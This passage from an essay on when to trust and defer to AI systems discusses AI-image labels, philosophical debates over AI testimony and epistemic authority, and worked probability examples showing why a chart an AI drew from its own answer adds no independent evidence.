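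An experiment could separate these explanations by including posts with no picture. A careful reader who learns that a picture is AI-made should believe the claim about as much as if she had seen no picture. If she believes it less than that, she is treating the label as evidence against the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not include such posts, so their results show that labels change belief in both directions but leave some doubt about how.

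Missing labels are a problem under either explanation. When some AI-made images had no label, people believed more of the false claims that came with them. Dishonest users can exploit this, because taking a screenshot often removes the hidden data that some platforms use to identify AI-made images. They may then gain credibility, while honest users who label their pictures lose it. People were also poor at telling when labels were missing. Even in the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% thought they had seen AI-made images without labels.

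Even so, 75.7% of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Several governments also require disclosure. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Article 50) oblige large platforms, search engines and providers of generative AI to disclose AI-generated and manipulated content. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the AI Act often requires labels only on contentious content, whereas most people in their discussion groups wanted them on every AI-made image. The narrower rule could encourage people to read a label as a warning that an image may be false, since they would rarely see one on a harmless picture.

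Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain what labels mean and find ways to certify authentic material. YouTube already marks some videos as "Captured with a camera" when signed data in the file confirms it. This would help viewers who want to know whether a recording captured something real. But people could misread this label just as they misread the absence of an AI label, because the photograph in the Chernobyl post also came from a camera.

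## When to defer to an AI that presents evidence

To defer is to adopt a belief because a better-placed source holds or states it. Few people who ask an AI system about Mill Lane can count the traffic themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust its answer and whether its chart should make them more confident. Both decisions depend partly on what kind of source an AI system is.

### Testimony, instrument reading or neither

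*Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) describes the orthodox view among philosophers that chatbots are at most instruments, and that people learn from them as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) gives the usual reasons for denying that chatbots testify. Most theories require a testifier to intend to inform, to be answerable for the truth of what she says, and to be capable of betraying people's trust. A car's navigation system that announces a closed road meets none of these conditions. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that a passenger who hears one has a good basis for believing it.

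If an AI system is an instrument, its user needs a reason to think it reliable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that people may trust their senses without such a reason but need one for an instrument, and get it from repeated success. A driver who has never run out of fuel while the gauge showed some left has this kind of support, and she doesn't have to judge whether the gauge is sincere. When an instrument fails, people blame whoever programmed it or the way they used it, as Sanford Goldberg points out about computers.

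Sosa's requirement is harder to meet with an AI system than with a fuel gauge. The gauge measures one thing, and a driver soon finds out if it is wrong. An AI system may answer questions about traffic, medicine and tax, and its user may never learn which answers were mistaken. Its accuracy on tax is limited evidence of its accuracy on traffic. The fuel level also causes the gauge's reading, whereas an AI system's sentence about Mill Lane may or may not depend on the council's counts, and the wording doesn't show whether it does.

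The comparison with testimony also has some merit. People take in an AI answer as they take in a person's, by understanding what it says, and they can ask for reasons. Testimony also doesn't always require an intention to inform. Freiman mentions Jennifer Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which inform readers although Plath did not write them for publication. A user who treats an AI answer as testimony should ask what she would ask about a witness, including whether the source was in a position to know and whether anyone will be held responsible for a false statement.

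It is hard to say who is accountable when an AI presents evidence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that philosophers of science largely accept that scientists must trust one another. They also largely accept that such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. The experiments by Mahr and Csibra suggest that people believe "I saw it" partly because the speaker risks blame. A chatbot that produces the sentence "I checked the council's figures" faces no such risk, though the company behind it might.

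Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a claim or allow people to infer one. An AI system must have generated it, with no other person directly involved in producing or delivering it. Receiving it must also resemble receiving the same message from a person, and this resemblance is a matter of degree. A defibrillator's recorded instructions fail the second condition, and so does a person's text message that a phone reads aloud. The people and institutions behind the system are responsible for the claims in AI-testimony, although Freiman leaves open how they should share that responsibility.

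Freiman allows people to infer claims from pictures, so an AI system's chart of Mill Lane can also be AI-testimony. If so, the chart is a second statement from the same source, which greatly affects how much it adds to the first.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new or revised concepts help much with the practical questions. He suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists use a model, without claiming that they are. Bell has a point, since users can't decide whether to believe an answer by calling it AI-testimony. Whatever the label, they need to know how often the system is right about questions like theirs, and who would find out and care if it were wrong.

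### Letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when a person knows a human authority is right more often than she is, she should let the authority's verdict replace her own reasons instead of adding to them. Applied to AI, her argument implies that a user who knows the system is right more often than she is should treat its verdict the same way. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (Jarczewski, 2025) traces this "preemption" thesis to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had argued that the commands of a legitimate authority replace a person's own reasons for acting.

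The main argument for preemption concerns track records. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains that if a source reliably does better than you, you are most likely to reach the truth by believing what it tells you. If you compromise between its verdict and your own judgment, you will sometimes reject the verdict, and you will usually be wrong when you do.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user working alone is right 65% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Over 100 questions they disagree on 41, because only the system is right on 28 (100 × 0.8 × 0.35) and only she is right on 13 (100 × 0.2 × 0.65). If she always follows the system, she gets 80 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 72 or 73.

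The numbers support following the system's answers, but they don't show that she should ignore her own view. When she and the system agree, they are right on 52 of 59 questions, or 88%. When they disagree, the system is right on 28 of 41, or 68%. A user who weighs both opinions correctly will accept the same answers as one who simply follows the system, but she will be more confident in the answers she agrees with and will know to check the others first if she has time for only a few. A user who relies only on the system's verdict would be 80% confident in every answer.

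A defender of preemption can reply that the user would have to know how good her own judgment is, and people often don't. Berger and colleagues found that people stick to their own opinion too often. A user who thinks she is right 85% of the time, but is actually right 65% of the time, will keep her own answer in every disagreement and lose the whole benefit of the system, a mistake that a simple rule would prevent.

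### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski's argument seems to need only a reliable source, but the usual definition of an authority requires more. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes the standard objection to counting AI systems as authorities. The objection is that an authority knows or understands far more about a subject than a novice does, and large language models can't know or understand anything because they have no beliefs.

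Rico Hauswald, whose 2025 article Mizrahi is answering, notes that people nevertheless relate to these models much as novices relate to experts. He sees three ways to respond: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition. He prefers to change the definition. On his account, someone defers to a language model when she takes its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, strong enough for her to believe those claims. This is reasonable as long as the outputs are reliably connected to the truth. Bell reports that Hauswald supports the change by pointing out that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs or do not testify.

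Mizrahi has two objections. He argues first that language models may be "bullshit machines" in the philosophical sense, meaning that they produce statements without regard to whether they are true. If so, their outputs don't deserve respect as signs of the truth. His second objection is that the models can't take responsibility for what they produce.

The first objection, that a model has no regard for the truth, is weaker than it sounds. Hauswald asks a fair question in the title of his response, *Why Shouldn’t There be Reliable “Bullshit Machines”?* A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, but its readings still follow the temperature. Whether we should believe a model depends on whether its answers are right more often when the evidence supports them, and we can test that without knowing whether the model cares. Mizrahi could answer that a person who cares about the truth will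 often stop when she reaches the limits of her knowledge, whereas a model's fluent answer gives no sign that the subject is unfamiliar to it. That is a good reason to test a system on each subject separately, but it doesn't show that no system could pass.

Accountability is a more serious problem because it affects whether a source stays reliable. A human expert who misleads people may lose her reputation, which gives her a continuing reason to be careful. With an AI system, that pressure has to fall on the company that makes it.

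Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding a subject and exercising intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. They therefore reject a duty to rely on a system just because its predictions are highly accurate. But in their view, a person who uses such a system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that agent can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), AI by itself can also hold "weak authority in certain contexts".

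Hauswald's best answer is that a user who wants to know whether traffic fell needs only a source that is usually right, even if it doesn't understand traffic. The best reply on behalf of Ferrario and colleagues is that understanding matters when circumstances change. Somebody who understands traffic counts will realise that a figure from the school holidays is a poor guide to term time, even if she has never seen that mistake before. If an AI system's test questions never included such a case, we can't tell from even an excellent record whether it would catch the mistake.

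A person and an accurate system don't become a hybrid expert merely by working together. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the model's own explanations accepted about 60% of its wrong answers, so they were too credulous to form an expert with it. Ferrario and colleagues require the person to "appropriate" the system successfully, but whether this requirement solves the problem depends largely on what counts as success.

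### Lange's case for weighing all the evidence

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. He argues for a total evidence view, in which the user treats the system's verdict as one reason, often a weighty one, and combines it with her others. He takes three objections from the debate about human authorities and argues that each is stronger for AI.

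One objection to preemption is that an authority may not have considered everything a layperson knows. Someone who lives on Mill Lane may know that the council's counter was broken for most of March. A person who consults a human expert will often wonder whether the expert has heard about it. Lange fears that an AI system's general success leads people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A defender of preemption could reply that authorities need only do better on average, not be infallible. This is true, but the resident has a particular reason to think that this answer is worse than most.

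Lange also objects, following Lackey, that preemption traps people who trust the wrong authority. If they set aside their own reasons whenever the authority speaks, they have nothing left to question it with. He thinks AI makes this worse because AI systems can shape what people see and don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that would warn a user of trouble.

The claim about hesitation is too strong, because AI systems can state how confident they are. Those statements helped people judge answers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although the reversed labels that Fregosi and colleagues tested misled people. The total evidence view also helps less than Lange suggests, because someone whose news, friends and search results all come from the same bad environment will find that the total evidence supports what that environment tells them.

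Lange also objects that preemption cuts people off from the basis of their beliefs. If a doctor replaces her own reasons for a diagnosis with an AI system's unexplained verdict, she understands less than before. After years of this, she may lose the skill to notice the system's mistakes. One could reply that a doctor might work through a case for practice and still let the system's verdict settle what she believes, but busy doctors might not keep this up.

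In place of preemption, Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI system that has earned authority, but withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or makes the same errors repeatedly.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

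The resident who knows about the broken counter is in the last situation. She could tell the system that the counter is broken and ask again, or decide for herself how much it matters.

This is closer to preemption than the name suggests, because the user defers outside the four situations and some defenders of preemption already allow exceptions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Lange and Hexsel might well give the same advice about most questions. The remaining dispute is about how wide the exceptions should be and whether a user's own reasons should affect her confidence when no exception applies.

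The exceptions also require knowledge that many users lack. A patient can't easily find out where a system has been validated or whether it repeats its errors. Lange admits that few current AI systems would easily meet his conditions for authority, which include sustained accuracy in a field, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect problems. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote, but greater capability meets only some of these conditions. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one job, have passed clinical tests and let a clinician question an odd result.

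### Counting one witness twice

On the total evidence view, people should weigh all the evidence they have, so they need to know how much they have. They can easily misjudge this when an AI system illustrates its own answers.

A reader asks the earlier system, which is right 80% of the time, whether traffic on Mill Lane has fallen. She thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand, and the system answers yes. If it is equally accurate whichever answer is true, it is four times as likely to say yes when traffic has fallen as when it has not (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Her odds therefore rise from even to 4 to 1, and she should be 80% confident that traffic has fallen.

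The system then draws a chart that shows a fall. If the reader treats the chart as a second witness, as reliable as the first and independent of it, she multiplies again:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. But suppose the system drew the chart from its own answer. Once it had answered yes, it was going to draw a falling chart whether or not traffic had fallen. The correct calculation uses the probability of the chart given that the system has already answered yes:

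final odds = prior odds × ratio for the answer × ratio for the chart, given the answer = 1 × 4 × 1 = 4

She should still be 80% confident, because the chart tells her nothing new about the traffic after the first sentence. If she counts the chart as a second independent source, her confidence rises to about 94%. Over 100 such answers, she will expect about 6 to be wrong, but about 20 will be. Counting a spoken summary of the chart as a third source would raise her odds to 64 to 1, or more than 98%.

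Many charts fall in between. Suppose the system recomputes the result for the chart, so that the chart sometimes contradicts the earlier answer. When the answer was right, the chart agrees with it 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, the chart repeats the mistake 70% of the time, because the same misreading of the question or the same bad source misleads the system twice. Agreement is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely when the answer is right (0.95 ÷ 0.7), and it raises her confidence only to 84%. Disagreement would be more informative, because it is six times as likely when the answer is wrong (0.3 ÷ 0.05).

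Now suppose the system draws its chart from the council's daily counts and puts the file next to the chart. The reader opens the file, confirms that it came from the council and calculates the averages. Suppose also that the file would support a correct answer 95% of the time and a wrong one only 10% of the time, because the counter may have failed. The table compares the possibilities. In each case, the reader starts out 80% confident in the system's answer after reading it.

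| What the reader then learns | Likelihood ratio | How confident she should be |
|---|---|---|
| The system drew a matching chart from its answer | 1 | 80% |
| The system worked out a chart afresh, and it agrees | 1.4 | 84% |
| An independent source, also right 80% of the time, agrees | 4 | 94% |
| She checks the council's file, and it supports the answer | 9.5 | 97% |
| She checks the council's file, and it contradicts the answer | 1/18 | 18% |

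The file is strong evidence because it could have contradicted the answer. The chart was drawn from the answer and could not have contradicted it, so it provides no confirmation, however clear it looks. The chart may still help her find a mistake. If its labels show that the "after" figure comes only from August, she has learned something about how the system reached its answer, and she should be less confident in that answer than before.

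A file that a user could open but doesn't is much weaker evidence for her than one she has read. A company that publishes its data risks some exposure, but the risk is small if hardly anybody looks, and the participants in Li and Aral's experiment barely reacted to broken links. She also gains little by asking her neighbours if they all asked the same AI system, because their answers aren't independent.

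### Following the system or weighing its support

In principle, weighing all the evidence does at least as well on average as ignoring some of it, but people miscount witnesses and misjudge explanations. The choice is therefore between always following a reliable system and weighing the evidence it presents while making those errors.

Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right. As before, H is the share of right answers that a user accepts after weighing the support, and F is the share of wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer means reaching the right one, so:

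correct judgments if she follows every answer = *p*

correct judgments if she weighs the support = *p*H + (1 − *p*)(1 − F)

Weighing the AI's evidence does better than always deferring when a person rejects more wrong answers than right ones, that is, when (1 − *p*)(1 − F) is greater than *p*(1 − H). Here *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, H is the share of right answers the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers the person accepts.

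Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100, and a user accepts 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. She is better than chance at spotting errors, but because most of the answers are right, she rejects 12 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. She ends up with 76 correct judgments, four fewer than if she had accepted everything. To do better than the system, she would have to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

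People sometimes do no better than if they had always followed the AI. In the meal-planning study by Chen and colleagues, when only the participant or only the AI was right at first, participants ended up right in 45% of cases. They would have been right in 70% if they had followed the AI every time. Spillner and colleagues' participants put in more effort than simply accepting every prediction would have taken, but did about as well.

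These results favour preemption, but the participants had little knowledge that the AI system lacked, so Lange's exception for independent reasons would seldom have applied. Other experiments favour weighing. The model that Warren and colleagues tested was right only half the time, and participants who had the documents used far more of its right verdicts than its wrong ones. Irons and colleagues' figures imply that, for people with the full article, weighing produces more correct answers than always following the system until the system is right about 89% of the time. Above that level, readers reject more right answers than wrong ones.

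A user who rejects 12 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones still does less harm than one who accepts all 20 if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be with drug doses.

Another drawback of following every answer, which a count of correct judgments leaves out, is that the follower accepts every error and never discovers one. If an update lowered the system's accuracy from 95% to 70%, she would go on as before. Only the system's track record justifies her policy, but the policy gives her no new information about that record. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension for laypeople, who have to use evidence to identify an authority and then take the authority at its word.

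One way to ease the tension is to separate checking the system from using its answers. A user, or preferably an organisation with more time and skill, can check a random sample of answers against independent records, and people can follow the system on the rest while the results are good. Suppose an auditor checks 20 answers and raises the alarm if 3 or more are wrong. If the system's accuracy has fallen to 70%, she will catch the drop about 96% of the time. If its accuracy is still 95%, she will raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. She has to check the answers against an independent source such as the council's file. If she uses charts that the system drew from its own answers, it will pass every audit, because the charts will match even the wrong answers.

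A user does better to follow an AI system when someone has measured its accuracy on the kind of question she is asking, that accuracy is well above her own, and she is poor at telling good support from bad. Someone also needs to keep checking the system's accuracy, because she won't be able to detect a decline from her own judgment or the system's explanations. She does better to weigh the evidence herself when she can inspect material that would look different if the answer were wrong, when she knows something relevant that the system probably does not, or when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. If nobody has measured the system's accuracy on questions like hers and she can't check the answer herself, she has no track record to rely on and little evidence to weigh, so she would do better to look for another source or remain unsure.
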